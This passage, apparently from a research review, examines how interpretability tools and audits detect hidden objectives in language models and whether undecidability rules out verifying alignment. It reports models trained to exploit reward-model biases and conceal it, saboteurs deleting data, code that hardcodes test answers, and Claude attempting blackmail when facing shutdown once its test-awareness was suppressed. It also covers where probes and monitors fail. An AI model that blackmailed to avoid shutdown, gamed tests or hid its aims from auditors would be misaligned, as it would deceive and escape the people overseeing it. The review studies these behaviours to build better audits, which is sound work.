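Simple arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons lowers the gap by 1. If the gap is 3, any four neurons reverse the answer, so the group contains three separate sets of four that can each reverse it. If the gap is 7, reversing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. The model computes the answer the same way in both cases. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were roughly additive, so separate subsets are weak evidence of separate algorithms. The study is also a pilot, and Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results.

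Another of Yavuz's experiments suggests that ablation can mislead researchers about what neurons do. In a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the gap by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, and their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed this activity to answer but did not seem to use it to tell Paris from Stockholm, although the ablation result alone would normally count as good evidence that the neurons help to find the capital.

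### Features that depend on the random seed

Instead of starting from a task, some researchers try to list everything that a layer represents. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activity h as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions:

h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂, … are the same for every input, but the amounts c₁, c₂, … change, and most of them are zero for any one input. Training rewards an accurate sum with few non-zero amounts. Researchers call these directions features, and they give each one a label, such as "capital cities", after looking at the inputs that activate it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) classes them as linear features, along with those that distributed alignment search finds, so both methods depend on the linear assumption.

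An autoencoder's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from a Llama model with eight billion parameters, changing only the seed. Each had about 131,000 features, and only around 30% of these had a counterpart under the other seed.

The other 70% aren't necessarily false, because two autoencoders can group the same things differently and describe the model's activity about equally well. One may have separate features for European and African capitals, while the other divides the same cities into large and small ones. But a list of features is partly a product of the autoencoder, so researchers can't treat it as the model's own inventory of concepts. A developer who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder might have found one by training it with a different seed.

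### What different descriptions share

Some mathematical results limit how much representations can vary. In 2021 Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved one that covers the last step of many language models. For a text x, such a model computes a list of numbers f(x), and it has another list g(w) for each word w in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products to get the word's score, f(x)·g(w). The difference between the scores of two words gives the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that a second model, with lists f* and g*, gives exactly the same probabilities. Then for every text x, every word w and a fixed comparison word w₀,

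f(x)·[g(w) − g(w₀)] = f*(x)·[g*(w) − g*(w₀)].

If f(x) contains d numbers, then d sufficiently different words give d equations, which are enough to solve for f(x). The solution has the form

f(x) = A f*(x),

where A is a table of numbers that is the same for every text. So two models with the same function have the same final representation, apart from a linear conversion. Anything that a researcher can read linearly from one, she can also read linearly from the other.

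The theorem supports the use of linear methods, but it requires exactly equal probabilities and does not cover how earlier layers arrive at the final representation. It also does not identify particular features, since a linear conversion can turn a and b into a + b and a − b. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which changes of representation leave a given explanation valid. In the pair network, a researcher can still patch the comparison of x₁ with x₂ by itself after a change that mixes h₁ only with h₂. If the change mixes h₁ with h₃, she must first undo the mixing.

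Different descriptions of one network can also be true at the same time. "The neuron h₁ responds when x₁ is greater than x₂" and "the network compares x₁ with x₂" are both correct, at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where two formulations of mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They accept that a researcher who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. Chen and colleagues consider each of their circuits a real way for the model to do the task, and object only to calling any one of them *the* mechanism.

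These replies work well for explanations that agree about every input and every intervention. But a label such as "gender controls the verb" also implies something about what the model will do when nobody is patching it. That implication is wrong, and more detail or a different point of view would not make it true.

### Which ambiguities matter for safety

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. To prove that a model never states a false dose, a developer needs only one correct account of its computation that implies this. The proof would hold even if 45,000 other accounts were also correct, just as the proof about a division circuit doesn't depend on the circuit having only one description.

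Redundancy matters more when a developer wants to remove a behaviour. In GPT-2, cutting any one of the three core connections barely affected performance on the task. A developer who disabled a single circuit for a dangerous skill could find that the model still performs the skill just as well. She can check for this by testing the model after the change, but she would miss another circuit that the model uses only on inputs she didn't test.

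A false match is most dangerous in a monitor. Suppose researchers find a direction in the truthful assistant, label it "honesty", and show that patching it makes the answers true or false as predicted. The direction might combine a signal that tracks whether a statement sounds believable to the markers with another that steers the answer. It would still be useful for control, because pushing on it changes what the assistant says. But a monitor that read the same direction would give a high honesty score to any lie the markers would believe. To detect this problem, the researchers would need to test the monitor, without patching, on believable answers they already know to be lies.

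## What have interpretability tools found, and what have they missed?

To test whether a tool can uncover what a model has learned, researchers need a model with a hidden trait they already know about. They can train the trait into the model, then ask people who weren't told about it to find it. Anthropic ran such a test, which it called an auditing game, in March 2025.

### Finding a planted objective

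Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a chatbot's answers during training in place of people. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes their training method. The model was first trained on invented documents about some 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

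Four teams then investigated the model, with different levels of access to its internals, and three of them found the hidden objective. Marks and others also tested how often two prompting tricks revealed something about the model's biases. It happened in 1.2% of samples when they made the model write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they made it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. Another audit examined the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into a list of features. This was easier than a real audit because the autoencoder had been trained on the same invented documents as the model.

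The open replication used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. The model exploited even biases that the later training had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. After training to resist questioning, it almost never revealed this aim under either prompting trick. But its internals still contained evidence of the behavior. One of the autoencoder's 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or urging users to vote.

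A team of auditors might not have recognised the feature's new role. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers who noticed the new role already knew the hidden objective. They did not run an auditing game and were unsure whether the feature would have led anyone to that objective.

Anthropic's next game, in January 2026, relied on behaviour alone. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that an auditor had two hours to classify five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. The auditor classified all five correctly with the help of an automated agent that had generated about 2,100 test conversations. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged individual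 conversations with the other two, but averaging the scores hid this evidence, and the auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The game is therefore weak evidence about how well an audit would work against a model that conceals its aims.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

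Finding out which tools work best in general takes more than a handful of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of the same Llama model, one behaviour per copy. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other, which made 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

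The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. In three of the sets, a helper model generated many varied prompts for the auditor.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
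| Text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User messages for the model to write, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty through its internals | 22.3% |

The honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Other tools that use a model's internals did better. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the more effective training against confession.

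Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped the agent. One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an autoencoder, and 15 with a helper to generate forced openings. The autoencoder helped because features related to regulation prompted the agent to ask about the subject. No tool that used the models' internals helped it find the praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. On some models, it found this praise in at least 14 of 16 runs by having them write user messages.

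These scores depend on the agent as well as the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better auditor might have learned more from the same evidence. However, *AuditBench* cites work by Minder and others showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. Behaviours that arise by accident over a long training run could be harder to find.

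### Probes for a hidden switch

Researchers have deliberately trained models to change their behaviour on a cue, such as the year given in the prompt. They can then test whether the change is visible inside the model with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

If s is above a threshold, the probe classifies the model as in its harmful state. Anthropic found that simple probes like this could separate the two states.

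Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he was surprised by how well these probes seemed to generalise. He wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

Training a model to behave one way when a cue is present and another way when it is absent pushes the network to represent the two states separately. A model that became deceptive as a side effect of ordinary training might not separate honest and deceptive states so clearly. Or it might represent different kinds of deception in different ways, and a probe built for one kind could miss the others.

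A probe also measures only the model's present state. If a model would lie after gaining power, but nothing in its current input suggests that it has power, there may be no harmful state to detect. Charbel-Raphaël similarly expects that if a model deceives only when given a particular cue, a sparse autoencoder trained on its activity without that cue would reveal no feature for deception. Probes are therefore more promising for monitoring a model during use, when they might detect the switch to deception, than for certifying it beforehand.

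### Reading words a model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activity into a list of words. They calculated how a tiny change in that activity would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. The result for each layer is a table of numbers J. For any activity h, the lens then gives

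lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activity tends to make the model produce in many contexts, even if it isn't about to produce them in this one.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. In its middle layers the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. They also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night". At the start of the second line the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "coming fight".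 After they swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, replacing the lens direction for that step with one for another concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. A stricter test used the same swap for different questions. If the lens direction for France stands for France, replacing it with the one for China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did, but across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials (40%). They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

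Patching can create connections that the model doesn't normally use, so the team also tested whether the lens had found the important part of the activity. They built a direction for each intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on 6% when the team held the first part fixed. This is strong evidence that, for these questions, the model's reasoning passes through directions that people can read.

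Other computations don't pass through them. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French", then asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The team concludes that the lens covers flexible reasoning better than routine processing, and warns that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it too. The lens can also only read concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

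In their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers. The comparison with consciousness is controversial, but the results about spiders and rhymes do not depend on it.

### What the lens adds to a safety test

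In one of the paper's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 is placed in a staged scenario where it reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them its written reasoning described the situation as a test. The researchers then removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Mentions of a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

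By the rule of three, 180 clean runs would bound the rate of blackmail at about 1.7%, but this experiment is a reason not to apply that bound to situations the model treats as real. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail in real use, because removing the directions may have affected the model in other ways. It still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

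The team also tried the lens on the model from the March 2025 auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 as the model began its answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never did so in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older tool, which applies W directly to h without the correction J, showed neither word, so an auditor with only that tool could have concluded that there was nothing to find. The researchers knew which words to count, but an auditor using the lens would have had to pick them out from the others on the list.

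Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it was asked to write a checker for credit-card numbers, an ordinary request with no test to cheat on, the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top. No such signs appeared on prompts unrelated to programming, so an auditor who didn't ask about code would have missed them. The words also appeared in an earlier version of the model that had been trained on documents about the cheating but not yet rewarded for cheating. The lens may therefore have detected the content of those documents rather than an intention to cheat.

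Gurnee and others also used the lens to devise a way to change a model's behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state relevant ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved on uninterrupted tasks, although they had not directly trained it to behave better in them. Removing the lens directions for words such as "honest" and "integrity" largely undid the improvement. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label, because the researchers used their account of the model to predict the effect of a new kind of training.

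### Activity that nobody has explained

A sparse autoencoder replaces a layer's activity h with an approximation ĥ. The share of the activity it fails to explain is

average of |h − ĥ|² ÷ average of |h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activity. Charbel-Raphaël cites autoencoders that captured only 65% of the variance, which leaves 35% unexplained. He argues that a model rebuilt from such approximations would perform very poorly, and that much of what models can do isn't represented in the features at all.

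Variance is a poor measure of importance, so the 65% should not be treated as the share of the model that researchers understand. The lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, but they had most of the effect on the questions with an unspoken step. Something dangerous could likewise lie in a very small unexplained remainder, so researchers could not conclude that a model has no deceptive features even if an autoencoder captured 99% of the variance.

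Autoencoders have also disappointed as practical tools. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind found that they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, which was part of the background to its decision to deprioritize mechanistic interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël, however, mentions that the company Sieve claimed autoencoders let it control a model's output on a real programming task better than other methods did. Even so, he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy problems, apart from interpretation itself.

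### The case against taking networks apart

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these disappointments follow from the nature of the systems. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

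They also point out that early excitement has repeatedly given way to disappointment. In 2020, researchers found that a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network's output gave almost the same pictures after they randomised some of the network's layers. In 2021, others found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have one clear meaning in one collection of sentences and a different meaning in another. A 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model took months to find components involved in a single task, and these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

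The argument from size, like Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression, is much weaker against partial explanations. The explanation of the spider question takes one sentence, and it correctly predicted what would happen when researchers changed one part of the model's activity. Hendrycks and Hiscott also support some study of models' internals. They recommend looking for patterns across many neurons and using them to make models more honest or harder to attack. Linear probes and the Jacobian lens both work with such patterns, so their success partly supports this advice. It also makes Hendrycks and Hiscott's May 2025 claim that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" look too strong by the summer of 2026.

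Their point about unusual cases still holds, however. The lens averages over a thousand ordinary prompts, which helps to separate a word's general meaning from its use in one context, but this average may not describe what a direction does in a rare situation. Anyone using the lens as a safeguard in such situations needs separate evidence that it works there.

In reply to Charbel-Raphaël, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to judging a young science by its immediate uses. He argues that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding what it was, and that interpretability is the best hope for a principled understanding of how networks work. His argument is a good reason to continue the research, but not to rely on its present tools when deciding whether to release a model.

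Neel Nanda doubts that kind of reliance is justified for detecting deception. The results on the 56 models support him, since tools that used internals helped least with the models that were best at concealment. An unreliable detector can still be useful alongside others if it catches models they miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses half. Together they would miss only 10% if their failures were independent, but still 20% if every model that fooled the tests also fooled the probe. Researchers still disagree about how much the failures of different methods overlap. Auditing games could measure this if their results listed which models each tool missed, and not just how many.

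The experiments refute the claim that nothing can be learned from a model's internals. They also weaken the first premise of Arvan's argument, that models are too complex for researchers to read, because researchers have now read particular steps of a computation and changed the result in the way they predicted. But the experiments are far from showing that everything can be learned this way. After Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4, its researchers asked in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* how they could rule out serious problems that the audit had missed. Tests on models with planted secrets only partly answer this question, because they measure how often a tool finds the kinds of secret researchers thought to plant.

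## Does the halting problem make alignment undecidable?

Nobody can write a program that correctly determines, for every model, whether it is aligned. Such a program would free auditors from worrying about what their tools had missed. The proof that it is impossible goes back to a theorem that Alan Turing published in the 1930s, and several authors have concluded from it that people cannot contain, verify or control advanced AI.

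### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, or "halts". A program that keeps adding 1 to a positive number until the result is negative runs forever. For other programs, it is harder to tell. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it halts, because nobody knows whether such a number exists.

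The halting problem is to find one algorithm that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. If there were one, called H, a programmer could write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code. D then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

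### From halting to misbehaviour

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people. Their proof works equally well for lying:

1. Suppose a perfect checker exists, which says correctly of any program whether it would ever lie.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I without showing anything to the user, and then, if T ever stops, tells one lie.
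3. The new program lies if and only if T halts on I.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so the checker does not exist.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is under a thousand lines long, which a checker can decide by counting. If alignment means behaving acceptably on every input, it is a property of the function, so the theorem applies.

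To extend the argument from harm to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. Switching the machine off prevents harm without any prediction, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless actions. So the theorem rules out perfectly separating harmful from harmless actions, but it doesn't rule out preventing harm.

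*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, called containment impossible. The published version calls "total containment" impossible, and adds that approximate methods might leave an arbitrarily small error rate. This is a large concession, since a safety case only has to show that the risk is small enough. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, makes the broad claim in its title, but its text gives the narrower result that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would cause harm.

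### One checker for all programs

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, an assistant that answers every question with "2 + 2 = 4" is useless, but anyone who reads its code can prove that it never lies. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

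The ability to run any program does not by itself make a system's safety undecidable, although Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that this ability makes a superintelligence different. An assistant could run whatever program the user supplies in a sealed environment, discard the result, and then print "2 + 2 = 4". No algorithm can determine for every input whether this assistant will finish, but it never lies, because the only sentence it can print is true. The difficulty arises when the result of an arbitrary computation can affect what the system does. CSER points out that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, though it warns that a complex system might still be unpredictable in practice.

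A checker may also be allowed to answer "don't know". It can then avoid approving any unsafe program by approving only those it proves safe. It will fail to approve some safe programs, which is acceptable if it still approves enough useful ones. The theorem doesn't determine how many it can approve.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. In 2021 the case of five states was still open, with about 40 machines that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine beats the known record-holder, which writes 4,098 symbols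 and stops after 47,176,870 steps. People can therefore solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this can take decades even for a tiny program.

### Safety that is true but unprovable

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds an argument from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then it can neither prove nor refute some statements, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an AI system could be safe even though its verifier's formal system cannot prove it.

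For example, let F be the verifier's formal system. Suppose an assistant goes through all proofs in F, one after another, and tells a lie if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If F is consistent, there is no such proof and the assistant never lies. But a proof in F that the assistant never lies would give a proof in F that F is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician who adds the consistency of F as a new axiom can prove that the assistant never lies, although the enlarged system will have unprovable cases of its own.

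The mathematics is correct, but the assistant was built so that its behaviour depends on a deep question in logic. Nobody has given a reason to expect training to produce such a program by accident. A developer who cannot prove one design safe can also try another.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and claim that the theorems of Gödel and Turing make misalignment inevitable in sufficiently general AI. This does not follow from undecidability. The assistant that searches for a contradiction is safe if F is consistent, even though F cannot prove that the assistant is safe, so a system whose alignment is unprovable is not necessarily misaligned. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose letting differently misaligned agents keep one another in check. They ran ten ethical debates among language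 models, with 1,029 comments, and measured how far provocative participants changed the others' opinions. These experiments may bear on the proposal, but they do not test whether misalignment is inevitable.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that modify themselves by a rule Φ, which replaces the current program x with a new program Φ(x). Under certain assumptions about Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose function has stopped changing can have a permanent safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

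That inference is too strong. The theorem assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a developer can choose a rule that never does. Suppose she retrains the truthful assistant every week but always keeps the outer software that deletes numbers from its answers. The assistant's function may keep changing forever, but a single proof guarantees that no version ever states a false dose. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem does not apply when developers restrict the permitted changes enough, but says that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem doesn't establish how much capacity is lost, which is the important question.

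A developer might instead have a second AI supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. But a supervisor can refuse any change that comes without a proof of safety, a method called proof-carrying code, and checking a proof takes a much simpler program than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the checker can be fast, but objects that the AI would be unable to take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This is a reason to expect a less capable system, though the system can still be checked.

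### Wider claims that control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has defended similar conclusions for many years. In 2012 he advised people never to let an AI out of confinement. Gumbau Mezquita credits him with introducing "unverifiability" in 2017 as a name for limits on checking proofs, software and intelligent agents. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is among the works usually cited for extending such limits from checking AI to controlling it. In 2021 he objected that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle, and said that computer scientists normally establish that a problem is solvable before they invest in it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that a solution must exist, but it does not show that control is impossible.

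Some writers on internet forums compare the search for safe general AI to the search for perpetual motion. They argue that a controller has to sense its surroundings, model them, simulate the effects of its actions, compare those effects with a standard and correct them, and that every step has limits. In their view, the controller can correct only a tiny part of a machine's physical effects on the world. They also predict that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves without people would gradually change the planet to suit hardware, which tolerates temperatures and pressures that would kill humans.

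The comparison with perpetual motion is weak because thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, and nobody has found a comparable law against controlling AI. A controller also doesn't need to track every effect. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm without modelling how the air moves. The prediction about self-maintaining machines is more serious, but it concerns competition and selection, not computability. It also applies only if people build such machines and then lose the ability to stop them.

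### When the theorem reaches a real model

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory and running time. A network with fixed-precision numbers and a limited input length has neither. It puts each input through a fixed number of layers, so it always halts, and a finite table could list its output for every possible input. If a program can recognise an acceptable output, the obstacle to checking every row is the time it would take, not the halting problem. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that makes the same distinction between such networks and systems that can run any program.

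Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee should cover every finite machine the system might become. A 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which Gumbau Mezquita cites, implies that no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it is true in all finite structures. But a developer releases one machine at a time, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the question is decidable for any single machine.

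Agents come closer to the situation in Turing's proof. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model produces text in a loop, which might never reach its end marker if developers did not stop it after a fixed number of steps. An agent adds an outer loop that calls the model repeatedly. If the agent can run code, read and write files of unlimited size, and continue indefinitely, it can carry out any computation. A user could then ask it to run a program T and delete some records when T finishes. Deciding in advance whether an agent that obeys will ever delete them requires deciding whether T halts.

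Real agents have finite storage, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them either. A deterministic machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so after 2ᴹ steps it must have halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. That is about a million steps for 20 bits of memory, but about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ for a million bits, which is far less memory than a phone has, so in practice the problem might as well be undecidable. Limiting the running time helps much more. A tester can run an agent in a sandbox for a thousand steps to find out whether it misbehaves on a given task in that time. She still has to reproduce what the agent's tools would return, and nobody can list in advance everything it might read on the internet.

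### Building systems that can be checked

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check arbitrary models, and conclude that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start. Developers would begin with parts that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Halting is the easiest example. Each layer of a network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. Similarly, a final step that limits an image classifier's output to between 0 and 1 guarantees that range, whatever the network has learned.

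Melo and colleagues extend the idea to alignment with a judge function J(i, o), which determines whether the output o is acceptable for the input i. If the judge accepts the model's output, the user receives it. Otherwise the user receives a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept. The whole system then satisfies J on every input, even if nobody understands the model. Both the model and the judge have to halt, so they recommend a built-in guarantee, such as a counter that forces the model into a final state.

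They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true if the inputs have a limited length, but not in general. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and outputs a lie only if T has halted by then. The program halts for every n, but it outputs a lie for some n if and only if T halts on I. A checker that could detect this for all such programs would again solve the halting problem. The judge avoids this difficulty because it only has to assess one output at a time.

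Another of their suggestions is to give an AI the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. A system that maximised U would eventually prefer to stop. But whether a trained model maximises U depends on what it has learned, which is the thing nobody can check. A counter in the surrounding software doesn't have this weakness.

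The judge is also much harder to build for some properties than for others. It is easy to write one that rejects every answer containing a number, but a judge of truth would need the right answer to anything a user might ask, including questions like the one about ARC's diamond and the hacked camera. Judging each answer separately can also miss some dangers. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and others in which individually safe answers could be combined to reveal harmful information.

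Proving the parts safe is difficult for a different reason. A single layer can halt, but it can't be truthful or untruthful, and nobody has found a property that would make the whole network truthful if every layer had it. Engineers can design a division circuit around an equation that every step preserves, but training doesn't preserve such an equation unless developers build it into the architecture.

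*Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and others, would combine a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. Großmann objects that its guarantees would be only as good as the specification and the world model, and that having an accurate model of an open, changing world is a strong assumption. Melo and colleagues report no experiments of their own and leave applying their method to language models for future work. The closest existing equivalent they mention is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that block harmful outputs much as a judge would. These filters are learned, so there is no proof that they block everything they should.

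## How much computation does it take to verify a finite network?

The halting problem is no obstacle to checking a language model with a limited input length, but the number of possible prompts is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, known as tokens, the number of prompts that are 1,000 tokens long is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

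Checking every case is the crudest way to verify a network. Engineers can prove that a division circuit is correct without trying every division, and a similar shortcut might exist for networks. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires even with the best possible method.

### Degrees of difficulty

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the time or memory needed to solve it grows, in the worst case, with the problem's size n. Polynomial growth is no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, while exponential growth is growth like that of 2ⁿ. At n = 300, n³ is 27 million and 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

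| Class | Yes-or-no questions in the class |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can answer them in polynomial time. |
| NP | Whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence lets a computer confirm it in polynomial time. |
| coNP | Whenever the answer is no, some piece of evidence lets a computer confirm it in polynomial time. |
| PSPACE | A computer can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |
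| EXPSPACE | A computer can answer them with an exponential amount of memory, however long it takes. |

The question "Does any prompt make this model state a dose?" is in NP, because anyone who has such a prompt can check it by running the model. The question "Does this model never state a dose?" is in coNP, because such a prompt would show that the answer is no. A question is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every question in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can answer NP-complete questions (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Researchers have proved, however, that no polynomial-time method can answer EXPSPACE-complete questions.

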